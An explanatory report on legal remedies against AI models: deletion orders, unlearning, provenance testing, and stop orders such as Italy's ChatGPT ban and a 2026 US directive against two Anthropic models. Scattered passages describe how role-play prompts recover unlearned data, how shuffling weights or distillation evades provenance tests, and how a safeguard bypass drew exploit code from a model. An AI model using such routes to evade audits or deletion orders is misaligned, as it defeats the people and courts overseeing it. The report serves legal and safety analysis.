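US copyright law gives claimants a more direct route to deletion. Under section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, a court may order the destruction of infringing copies and of the printing plates, film negatives and other "articles by means of which" someone could reproduce them. A model might count as such an article if it can reproduce works it was trained on. Google researchers, for example, extracted more than 10,000 verbatim pieces of training data from ChatGPT. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that the weights are a copy themselves, because a machine can recover text from them even if a filter normally blocks it. This argument is most convincing for works that someone can extract.

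A judge does not have to use this power. The claimant must show an irreparable injury that money cannot adequately compensate. The balance of hardships must also justify the order, and the order must be consistent with the public interest. The FTC does not have to prove irreparable injury, so a copyright owner has the harder task in this respect.

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and asked for the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate the newspaper's work, along with the training sets. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar, found in February 2024 that four of 16 copyright complaints about generative AI explicitly asked the court to destroy models.

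No court is known to have granted such a request. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, won a ruling that Ross Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal research tool on Westlaw's material. (Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without permission.) An appeals court also ruled against Ross but stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross was already defunct, so destroying its model would have achieved little.

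In the authors' case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training AI on copyrighted books was fair use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* reports that he left a jury to decide the claims over more than seven million pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded. The remaining dispute was about how Anthropic had acquired and kept the files, which made it much harder for the authors to ask for the models to be deleted.

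The settlement therefore covered only the pirated files, which came from two libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 per work and certified that it had not used this material in any commercial model, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the authors. If that is right, even a "no bad bytes" rule would not require deleting Anthropic's commercial models because of material from those two libraries. But the certification does not cover research models or other sources. Mukherjee and Chang note that Alsup questioned why the proposed settlement did not require Anthropic to delete copies from Books3, another collection of pirated books.

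Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*). Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The settlement covers only past conduct and leaves authors free to sue over what the models produce. If a model reproduced an author's book nearly word for word, the author could therefore still ask a court to order the model destroyed.

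The $1.5 billion payment was more than half of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in that much about every eight days. A developer that expects to grow that fast may decide that a future settlement is worth the risk. This is a reason to also consider remedies that affect the use of the model.

### Remedies between payment and deletion

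Mukherjee and Chang propose a range of remedies for models with an unlawful origin. They reserve destruction for exceptional cases, such as when the infringement is wilful and continued, or when the developer cannot separate the unlawful material from the rest of the model.

A court could let the developer keep the model but make it pay a continuing royalty. Wilf-Townsend suggests a fee each time the model produces something sufficiently similar to the protected work. This gives the developer a reason to prevent such outputs by whatever method works best, and a judge could strengthen the incentive by setting the fee above the claimant's loss. But similarity is hard to measure, and a court would have to decide whether a text must match 80% of an article or 90% to trigger the fee. Royalties also suit copyright better than privacy, because a small payment for each disclosure of someone's medical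 history would not protect that person.

Removing one component is possible in some models. In a design called a mixture of experts, the model sends each piece of text to a few of its many internal modules. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a court could disable only the modules that the unlawful data affected, until the developer rebuilds them. But developers usually train these modules together, so the influence of one dataset is unlikely to stay in only a few of them. The remedy would work better for an add-on that a developer trained separately on the disputed data.

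A third option, drawn from trade secret law, is to bar the company from using the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. In *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining* (1965), an appeals court upheld an injunction that lasted as long as the defendant would have needed to develop the product independently. If unlawful data saved an AI developer four months of licensing negotiations, the bar would last four months. This remedy targets the developer's lead directly, and the judge has to estimate only the time saved, not the data's share of the model's value.

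Litigation is slow, however. The authors' case against Anthropic took almost two years from the complaint to final approval of the settlement. A frontier developer will often have replaced its model by then, and a bar on the old one would have almost no effect on it, so the bar would have to cover derivative models too. Mukherjee and Chang propose that once a court finds that a model's training infringed copyright, it should presume that models derived mainly from that one are also tainted. The developer could rebut this by proving an independent, lawful origin, or by showing that it had removed the influence of the infringing model.

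A bar that covers derivative models could be disproportionate. A developer with $17 billion in quarterly revenue and no other model to offer would lose about $23 billion in revenue over four months, and its customers would lose the service. A royalty or a filter costs less but needs continuing supervision from judges who may know little about the technology. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a court may sometimes prefer deletion simply because it is easier to administer.

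## How a model is deleted and how anyone can check

To delete a model, a developer has to find every file from which someone could run or rebuild it, and some of those files will be on other people's computers. The files are easy to copy. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a paper on tracing where models come from, puts a model with 7 billion weights at roughly 15 gigabytes. A compressed copy of one such model takes up 4.4 gigabytes, and either would fit on a memory stick. Frontier models are far larger, but one would still fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

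| What the developer has to find | Where it tends to be | Whether an order can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, including cleaned and reformatted versions | The developer's storage, data suppliers, contractors | Yes at the developer; a supplier may need its own order |
| Final weights | The developer's servers and rented cloud machines | Yes |
| Checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) | The same places, often many for each training run | Yes, if the order defines "model" broadly enough |
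| Backups | Archives, sometimes with another company | Yes, but someone has to look for them |
| Fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions | The developer and its customers | Yes for the developer's own versions, if the order covers derivative models |
| Models trained on the model's outputs | The developer, its customers and its competitors | Only at companies the order binds, and they are hard to identify |
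| Copies held by customers | Customers' own machines | Usually only indirectly, by making the developer ask for them back |
| Openly published weights | Anywhere | No, apart from the developer's own download page |

Developers save checkpoints during training so that they can resume after a fault. A checkpoint from the last day of training may be almost as good as the finished model, so a deletion order that covered only the finished weights would achieve very little.

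Derivative models are harder to find because nobody has to register them. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite research showing that more than 60% of its models have no listed parent. When a model causes harm, platforms and regulators often have no reliable way to connect it to a model family, according to *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026). Even if every model's ancestry were known, a court would have to decide how distant a derivative its deletion order should cover. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to presume that models derived mainly from an unlawful one are tainted. They would consider how much of the later model's training data came from the earlier model, whether the later model started from the earlier one's weights, and whether it got a core ability from the earlier one.

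Deleting a model is almost impossible once the public can download its weights, because nobody can withdraw every copy. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation from the International AI Safety Report that makes this point. A court can make the developer take down its own page, but thousands of people may already have the file, many of them in other countries.

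### Retraining and sharding

The surest alternative to permanently deleting a model is to retrain it from scratch without the unlawful data. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if some of its training data had never been used. Researchers call retraining from scratch "exact unlearning" because the new model was never trained on the removed data. The developer has to pay for the whole training run again, even to remove a single record.

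Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to delete data from a model that takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The developer splits its data at random into separate parts, called shards, and trains a small model on each one. When a user asks a question, all the small models answer and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote. If a record turns out to be unlawful, the developer removes it and retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

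The saving depends on how many shards the unlawful records fall into. Suppose there are S shards of equal size and m unlawful records, each equally likely to be in any shard. A given record misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so all m records miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^m. The developer has to retrain every shard that the records do not miss, and the expected number is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^m).

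With 20 shards and one unlawful record, the developer retrains one shard. By the formula, removing 10 records means retraining about 8 shards, and removing 100 means retraining 19.9, nearly all of them. If a full training run costs $200 million, each shard costs about $10 million, so removing 10 records costs about $80 million, and removing 100 saves almost nothing compared with retraining the whole model. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up lasts only while the number of requests stays below about three times the number of shards. With 20 shards, that limit is about 60 records, at which point the formula already has the developer retraining 19 shards.

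Slicing saves some more time. The developer feeds each shard to its model in stages and saves a checkpoint before each one, so retraining can start just before the stage that contained the bad record. For a single request, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) reports measurements for 20 shards with 50 slices each. Retraining was 4.63 times as fast for 8 requests on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on house-number photos. Sharding alone should make retraining about 3.0 and 1.7 times as fast, respectively, and slicing plausibly accounts for the rest.

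Sharding reduces accuracy because each small model learns from only a fraction of the data. On simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy fall by more than five percentage points once they used more than 20 shards. The loss was larger on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photos in 1,000 categories. A single model had the right category among its five best guesses 92.9% of the time, and sharding cut this by 16 points on average, or by 12 with a better way of combining the answers. Language is a harder task than sorting photos, so a frontier developer would probably lose a good deal of accuracy by splitting its text among 20 separately trained models.

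Bourtoule and colleagues narrowed the gap by starting every small model from one already trained on public data. With 10 shards, they lost only about four points of accuracy on a different set of photos, counting only the model's first guess. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, describes similar later work that confines retraining to small add-on modules. Both approaches assume that the shared base model was not trained on the unlawful data. If it was, the developer has to retrain the whole model.

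Random placement is also the worst case. A developer can put all the data it suspects is unlawful in one shard, and then removing a thousand unlawful records takes no more work than removing one. This is close to Locke Lord's advice to keep riskier data in a separate database, and it might suit a copyright dispute in which thousands of works came from one pirate library. But the developer has to choose this design before training, so a court can't impose it on a model that already exists.

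### Approximate unlearning and filters

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished weights instead of retraining the model. One common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted material, so that the model becomes worse at predicting it. Another, called RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted topic and is designed to leave its other representations unchanged. Both take a tiny fraction of the computing power of a new training run.

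A filter on requests or answers does not change the model's weights, so it protects people only while the developer controls access. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

Utsunomiya and colleagues object to the original copying. For the sake of argument, they assume that unlearning is perfect, meaning that the adjusted model gives exactly the same answers as one retrained without the data. A judge choosing a remedy cannot assume this, because current unlearning is far from perfect.

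### How often removed knowledge comes back

The largest recent audit, *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covered 398 publicly available models that had been made to "forget" a set of authors with eight methods. It used a standard test called TOFU, in which all the authors are invented. A model can get information about them only from the test's own data, so the researchers could compare each unlearned model with one that had never been trained on data about these authors.

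Song and colleagues asked each model about an author it was meant to forget, and counted how often the author's name was among the ten words that the model's middle layers pointed to most strongly. They used only questions where the model did not give the name in its answer. They scaled the results so that the model that had never read about the author scored 0 and the original model, before unlearning, scored 1. The median unlearned model scored 0.69. 85% of the models scored above zero, and the difference was statistically significant for 73%.

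The researchers then trained some of the models further on facts about a few of the forgotten authors, and asked about the others. If the knowledge were gone, this training should not have restored it. In models that an independent measure rated as shallowly unlearned, the revival rate was 80% for a method called GradDiff and 70% for RMU. In deeply unlearned models it was 2.5% for GradDiff and zero for RMU. Lasting removal was therefore possible on this test, but the same method can produce either result depending on its settings. A regulator that knows only which method a developer used can conclude very little about whether the knowledge is gone.

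When Song and colleagues trained models to do well on their audit, the average score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, an apparent improvement, but the revival rate rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the knowledge harder for the test to detect. A developer ordered to meet a target on one published test could produce the same result without meaning to. The audit also could not predict which facts would return. Its accuracy on single facts was 0.504, compared with 0.5 for guessing. So although the audit can show that a model is at risk, it can't be used to confirm that a particular person's data has gone.

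People can recover some of the knowledge without retraining the model. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), hostile prompts, such as requests to play a role, drew out supposedly forgotten information with average success rates of 73% to 84%, depending on the unlearning method. Indirect questions also work. For example, a model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is in. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and measured forgetting as the share of correct answers that a model lost. One method, applied to the smallest model, removed 64% of correct answers to questions that linked two facts in a chain, but only 28% when the question required reasoning backwards from something untrue. With another method, the model gave 44% more correct answers to these backwards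 questions than before unlearning.

Compressing a model can accidentally undo unlearning. Engineers compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits. Unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding can erase changes that small. So a customer who compresses an unlearned model to save memory may restore what the developer was ordered to remove.

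Newer methods do better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods mostly alter the strongest patterns in a model's internal representations, and that further training easily reverses those changes. Targeting the weaker patterns gave more lasting results. But a high score still does not guarantee that the forgetting will last. The method in *BLADE* (2026) beat seven others on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, scoring 0.97 against 0.83 for the runner-up, yet it too did worse after a single pass of training on the forgotten material. *PrivUn* (2026) points out that the standard benchmarks would miss this weakness because they cover only attackers who read a model's outputs, not those who change the model.

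One of the more robust approaches is also among those that need the most computing power. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes suppressing the unwanted knowledge in a model, then using that model's outputs to train a new one that starts from random weights. The new model learns the behavior in those outputs but much less of the suppressed knowledge. A variant that needs less computing power starts from the old weights after partly scrambling them, and the more they were scrambled, the better the resulting model resisted relearning the unwanted knowledge. A developer can therefore make deletion more certain by using more computing power, up to an amount that begins to resemble retraining.

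All this favours retraining where the law requires the data to be gone. Approximate unlearning may be enough where the developer keeps the weights private, monitors how people use the model, and faces a claim about only a few works. It is a poor basis for letting a developer publish the weights, because anyone could then do the further training.

### Checking that the developer complied

No test can show that no copy of a model remains. Regulators therefore rely mostly on sworn statements, like those the FTC required from Everalbum. The threat of a perjury charge gives the person signing a reason to look carefully, but it deters lying only if somebody is likely to discover the lie. An honest statement can also be wrong, for example if an engineer has forgotten about a backup.

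Records make such a statement easier to test. If a developer logs which data and starting weights went into each training run, and where it stored the results, an auditor can find every model that used an unlawful dataset. The auditor can then look for gaps, such as a run that used a lot of computing power but has no listed output. The auditor could also check the logs against the cloud company's bills, which the developer doesn't write. An outside auditor or a monitor inside the company could do this work if the order gives them access to the systems as well as the paperwork.

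Retraining needs this kind of evidence even more than deletion does. Bourtoule and colleagues treat the training procedure as the evidence that a record is gone, because the record cannot have influenced the model if the developer followed the procedure correctly. The auditor therefore has to inspect the code and the logs. With a sharded model, the auditor could also retrain one shard and compare the results, using a small fraction of the computation needed to train the whole system.

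### Tests of whether one model descends from another

Statistical tests can help determine whether a model in use now came from one that should no longer exist. The most reliable tests compare weights. A neural network does its calculations in thousands of small units whose order is arbitrary. Training starts from random numbers, so the twelfth unit in one model has nothing in common with the twelfth unit in an unrelated model. Further training changes the units but leaves them in the same order.

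*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a test. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. It then calculates exactly how likely such a close match would be if the models were unrelated. Among 210 pairs of models, it found all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its parent's original training used.

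A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, which does not affect how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that first matches up the two models' units. It identified every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained entire layers from scratch, but unlike the first test, it does not give an exact probability of error.

Downloading and comparing whole models takes time, so Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of each. They tested it on 15 real models with well-documented origins. It identified all 13 parent models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. It could also estimate the proportions in which models had been merged, in one case to within about one percentage point of the published figures. But with only 107 comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%, and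 at that rate a scan of all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face could wrongly flag about 80,000. The tool is therefore more useful to a regulator that already suspects someone than to one searching the whole internet.

These tests also need something to compare a suspected copy with, which is a problem once the developer has deleted the original. An order could solve this by requiring the developer to give the regulator a fingerprint of the model before deleting the weights, so that the regulator could recognise a surviving copy years later. The fingerprints in *modelDNA* take up about 1.5 megabytes, which is far too little data to run the model. No deletion order is known to have required this.

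If a company offers its model only as an online service, an investigator has to judge from the model's answers whether it was derived from another model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives both models the same random snippets of text and counts how often they predict the same next word. The test then checks whether they agree more often than the suspect model does with unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true matches. That is accurate enough to justify an inspection, but not to order the destruction of a product. The test also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the connection.

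Developers can prepare for such disputes by planting a secret phrase in a model before release. The model and models derived from it then give a set reply to that phrase. How well this works depends on the method. In *DNF* (2026), after two extra rounds of training, the detection rate fell to 0% for one type of planted phrase and stayed at 100% for another.

All the tests that compare weights miss distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. Zhu and colleagues count the new model as independent because it has its own random starting point. Yet distillation is an obvious way to get around a deletion order. A company could have its old model answer a few million questions, destroy the model as instructed, and train a successor on the answers.

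*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model learned from another model's outputs by comparing it with an earlier version of itself. If the later version is much better at predicting the outputs of a particular "teacher", it probably learned from that teacher. The test correctly determined whether the true teacher was among the candidates 83% of the time when the researchers had already calibrated it on other models with the same teacher. With a teacher that was new to the test, accuracy fell to 61%, where chance is 50%, and the test wrongly identified a substitute as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. The test also requires the teacher's written reasoning. When the researchers used only final answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, their success rate in identifying it as the teacher fell from 100% to zero.

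Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, got much better results in an easier setting. They trained 50 small models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary answers, then tested which group a suspect model resembled. The test caught every distilled model, with a false positive rate of about 2%. Rewording the teacher's text before training on it weakened the signal but did not hide it. However, the investigator has to know some of the questions used to train the suspect model, and training 100 comparison models would be extremely expensive at frontier scale. A regulator could get the questions from the developer's logs, which is another reason to secure the records before anything is deleted.

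### Deletion and frontier-level risk

A developer that destroys every copy and retrains without the unlawful data may still have an equally dangerous model, because lawful textbooks and papers also teach biology. To remove a dangerous ability, the developer has to select training data by subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more precise version, which used a small AI model to review documents containing suspicious terms, required less than 1% as much computing power as the training itself. The filtered models scored low on test questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

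The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas attackers can usually undo other safeguards within several hundred steps. An authority could order this kind of retraining to remove a dangerous ability, but that would be a conduct order about safety and would need a legal basis other than unlawful data.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined supplying the information with further training. Filtering probably also works less well against cyberattacks, because the skills involved overlap so much with ordinary programming.

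Deleting the whole model without a replacement removes the danger only until someone trains another. The developer still has its code, its lawful data and engineers who know which experiments failed, so the second attempt should be quicker than the first. To prevent that attempt, an order would also have to bar the developer from training a comparable model, much as the FTC barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. Competitors would still be free to train one. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that openly published models tended to be only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, anyone could download a similar model within about a year of the deletion.

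Deletion is most effective early, while all the copies are still on machines that the developer controls. After that, it depends on the cooperation of cloud companies, customers and anyone else with a copy. Perez warns more generally that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. But if the model is deleted early, investigators may lose evidence they need to find out what went wrong. None of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed fully specifies what a company must preserve when a system is stopped. Leaving a sealed copy with an outside custodian would preserve the evidence, but it would also add another copy that could be stolen.

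## Orders that stopped an AI service and what followed

A stop order only requires the company to cut off access to its service, which can take a few hours. It doesn't require deleting the model's weights, so nobody has to track down every copy. It is harder to decide afterwards what the company has to fix, who checks the fix, and when the service can return.

Aviation regulators have an established way of answering these questions. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX before anyone had determined the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020 but required each plane to receive specified corrections before flying again. Perez points out that AI governance has no comparable procedure. Authorities that have stopped AI services have largely improvised the conditions for their return.

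### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI paused ChatGPT after discovering a fault that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered a "temporary limitation" on OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*). The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. The company had 20 days to report what it had done in response, and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

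The order restricted the use of data, and OpenAI responded by blocking all connections from Italy on March 31. It did not block other products that ran on its models, such as GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code.

ChatGPT returned on April 28, after OpenAI had added age checks to keep out children under 13 and given people a way to object to the use of their data in future training. The company made these changes while negotiating with the authority to restore its service, so the order very probably caused them or at least brought them forward. But neither change removed anyone's data from the models OpenAI had already trained, so the company kept what it had gained from training that the authority had objected to. The authority later ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign.

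### Effects on programmers

The ban was sudden, covered only Italy and lasted four weeks, so economists could treat it as a natural experiment. They compared the change in Italians' activity with the change in nearby countries over the same dates, to remove the effect of anything that happened everywhere at once. Their data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which publicly records who did what and when.

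Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the ban was still in force. They replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a larger sample and reached different conclusions. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues studied a longer period in *Beyond Code* (2025) and disagreed with both earlier papers.

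| Study | Programmers | Period | Overall result | Less experienced programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days before the ban and two after | Software releases fell by about 50% among people who listed an organisation | No significant change in releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant change in output | Output and its quality rose |
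| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after | Output fell by 6.4% | Output fell by about 15% |

The 50% figure refers only to releases, which are finished versions of programs that other people can download. On an average day, only 2.4% of the programmers who listed an organisation published one, and the ban lowered that chance by 1.2 percentage points for two days. The researchers found no significant effect on these programmers' total activity or other measures of their output, and none on people who listed no organisation. They have since withdrawn the paper in favour of a larger study, so the figure should not be used as an estimate of the harm the ban caused.

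In the 2024 study, Kreitmeir and Raschky defined less experienced programmers as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later. On a typical day about 23% of these programmers produced something, and the ban raised this by about two percentage points. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these programmers proposed. One explanation is that ChatGPT's code in 2023 often contained errors that beginners could not spot, so they did better without it. The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on quantity. Testing many outcomes makes some likely to look significant by chance, and after the researchers corrected for this, only one of their three measures of output was even weakly significant.

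Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners, whom they defined as the quarter of programmers with the least time on GitHub. They argue that a few days are too short to show the effect on software projects, which go through repeated rounds of design, testing and feedback. The short period can't fully explain the disagreement, because their own results were similar when they looked only at the first week of the ban, the week Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The difference more likely comes from how the two teams defined beginners, which countries they used for comparison, and what they measured. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a person produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much each person produced.

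One result in *Beyond Code* is also hard to interpret. After ChatGPT returned, Italian programmers reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more than before the ban, an increase the paper attributes to ChatGPT. But if these activities depended on ChatGPT, the ban should have reduced them, and it did not significantly reduce them at any level of experience.

The ban probably had a modest effect on programmers, though it is unclear whether it helped or hurt beginners. The result is also specific to 2023. Programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, so a four-week stop of a leading service would probably disrupt their work far more.

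### How Italians got around the ban

A virtual private network, or VPN, makes a connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban. On the first working day after the ban, searches were 52 points higher than this estimate on Google's 100-point scale, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. The number of Italians using Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%.

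Searches for VPNs suggest that people wanted a way around the ban, but they don't show how many found one. Searches fell back within a few days, perhaps because people had succeeded or given up. The early surge also weakens a check in *Beyond Code*. Bonabi and colleagues analyzed the first week of the ban separately because they expected few people to be using VPNs by then, but searches for VPNs peaked that week.

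Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, analysed about 15,000 Italian posts about ChatGPT on the social network X. Most were negative about the ban, and some users helped each other get around it. The researchers concluded that such bans are probably ineffective, but their method makes this look more certain than it is, because they selected posts that contained words such as "VPN", "block" and "alternative". They were therefore bound to find many people discussing workarounds, while people who stopped using ChatGPT had less reason to post.

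Other evidence suggests that the ban did reduce use. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, tested financial analysts' reports for AI-written text. Analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Their forecasts also became less accurate. Many employers forbid VPNs on office computers, which may explain why the ban had more effect at work than the surge in searches suggests.

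Some people tried substitutes. Searches for PizzaGPT, an alternative chatbot, were among the fastest-rising alongside those for "ChatGPT". But there were few strong rivals. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard as an alternative still available to Italians, although Google did not launch it in the European Union until July 2023. A similar ban today would probably send more people to competitors, because they would have many more to choose from.

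### Share prices during the ban

To study the ban's effect on the stock market, Bertomeu and colleagues estimated how much of each company's work ChatGPT could do or speed up, and matched Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the shares of the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse. Smaller and newer companies suffered most. The researchers found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole.

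A 9% loss is implausibly large for four weeks without a chatbot that was only a few months old. If investors had priced in only the lost work, share prices should also have recovered when ChatGPT came back, but they did not recover notably in the following two months. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have damaged confidence in these companies' long-term prospects because investors feared further regulation. If so, that fear explains most of the loss. A regulator weighing a short stop order should therefore consider the signal it sends as well as the work it interrupts.

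These studies estimate lost output and lower share prices, but not the value to Italians of the ban's aims of keeping children off the service and letting people object to the use of their data. They therefore cannot show whether the ban was worth its cost.

### The US directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had stricter safeguards and was open to the public, while a small group of trusted organisations got Mythos 5 for defending computer systems against attack.

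Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. The company could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and left its older ones running. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this appeared to be the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

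The government has not published the directive or a detailed reason for it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, says the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It later emerged that researchers at Amazon had found the method. The method led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

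Anthropic complied but objected. It said the bypass was narrow, the flaws were minor, and the government had provided only verbal evidence. Outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to bypasses, and that releases of new frontier models would essentially stop if every narrow bypass led to a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

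Anthropic's strongest evidence came from testing other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code for the one exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others could check it by running the same tests.

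There is nevertheless a case for the government's caution. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and only the safeguards kept that ability from Fable 5's users. A method that unlocks a minor capability may lead to one that unlocks much more. Officials learned of the bypass within days of the release and could not have known how much it would unlock, and a mistaken pause is easier to reverse than a large cyberattack. This argument supports a short pause while experts investigate, but it gives less support to an order aimed at foreign nationals, since an American could have used the same bypass.

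### What Anthropic changed before the models returned

The classifier that Anthropic trained with the government's help blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The fix also burdens users, because the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, 19 days after the directive. Foreign organisations that had been due to receive Mythos 5 had to wait longer.

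The government published no conditions for the models' return. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment included the old safeguards, it undercuts the reason for withdrawing the model. Without a published standard, other developers cannot tell what kind of bypass would lead to a stop order or what repair would end one.

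Anthropic is trying to fill this gap with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They have begun drafting a scale that scores a bypass on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale would make future decisions more predictable. But the companies drafting it also develop or sell AI models, so they have a reason to set a high threshold for stop orders. A regulator would need to be able to set its own.

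Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier pre-release access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises could matter more than the classifier because they apply to future models and to more than one technique. But they are voluntary and extend nearly two years of cooperation, so the directive is only partly responsible for them. The classifier may become less strict than it was in July, since Anthropic said it would adjust it to block fewer harmless requests.

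The episode may also have influenced other developers. According to Perez, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June at the government's request, though under protest. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If developers adopt such checks, a similar directive in the future would cut off only foreign users.

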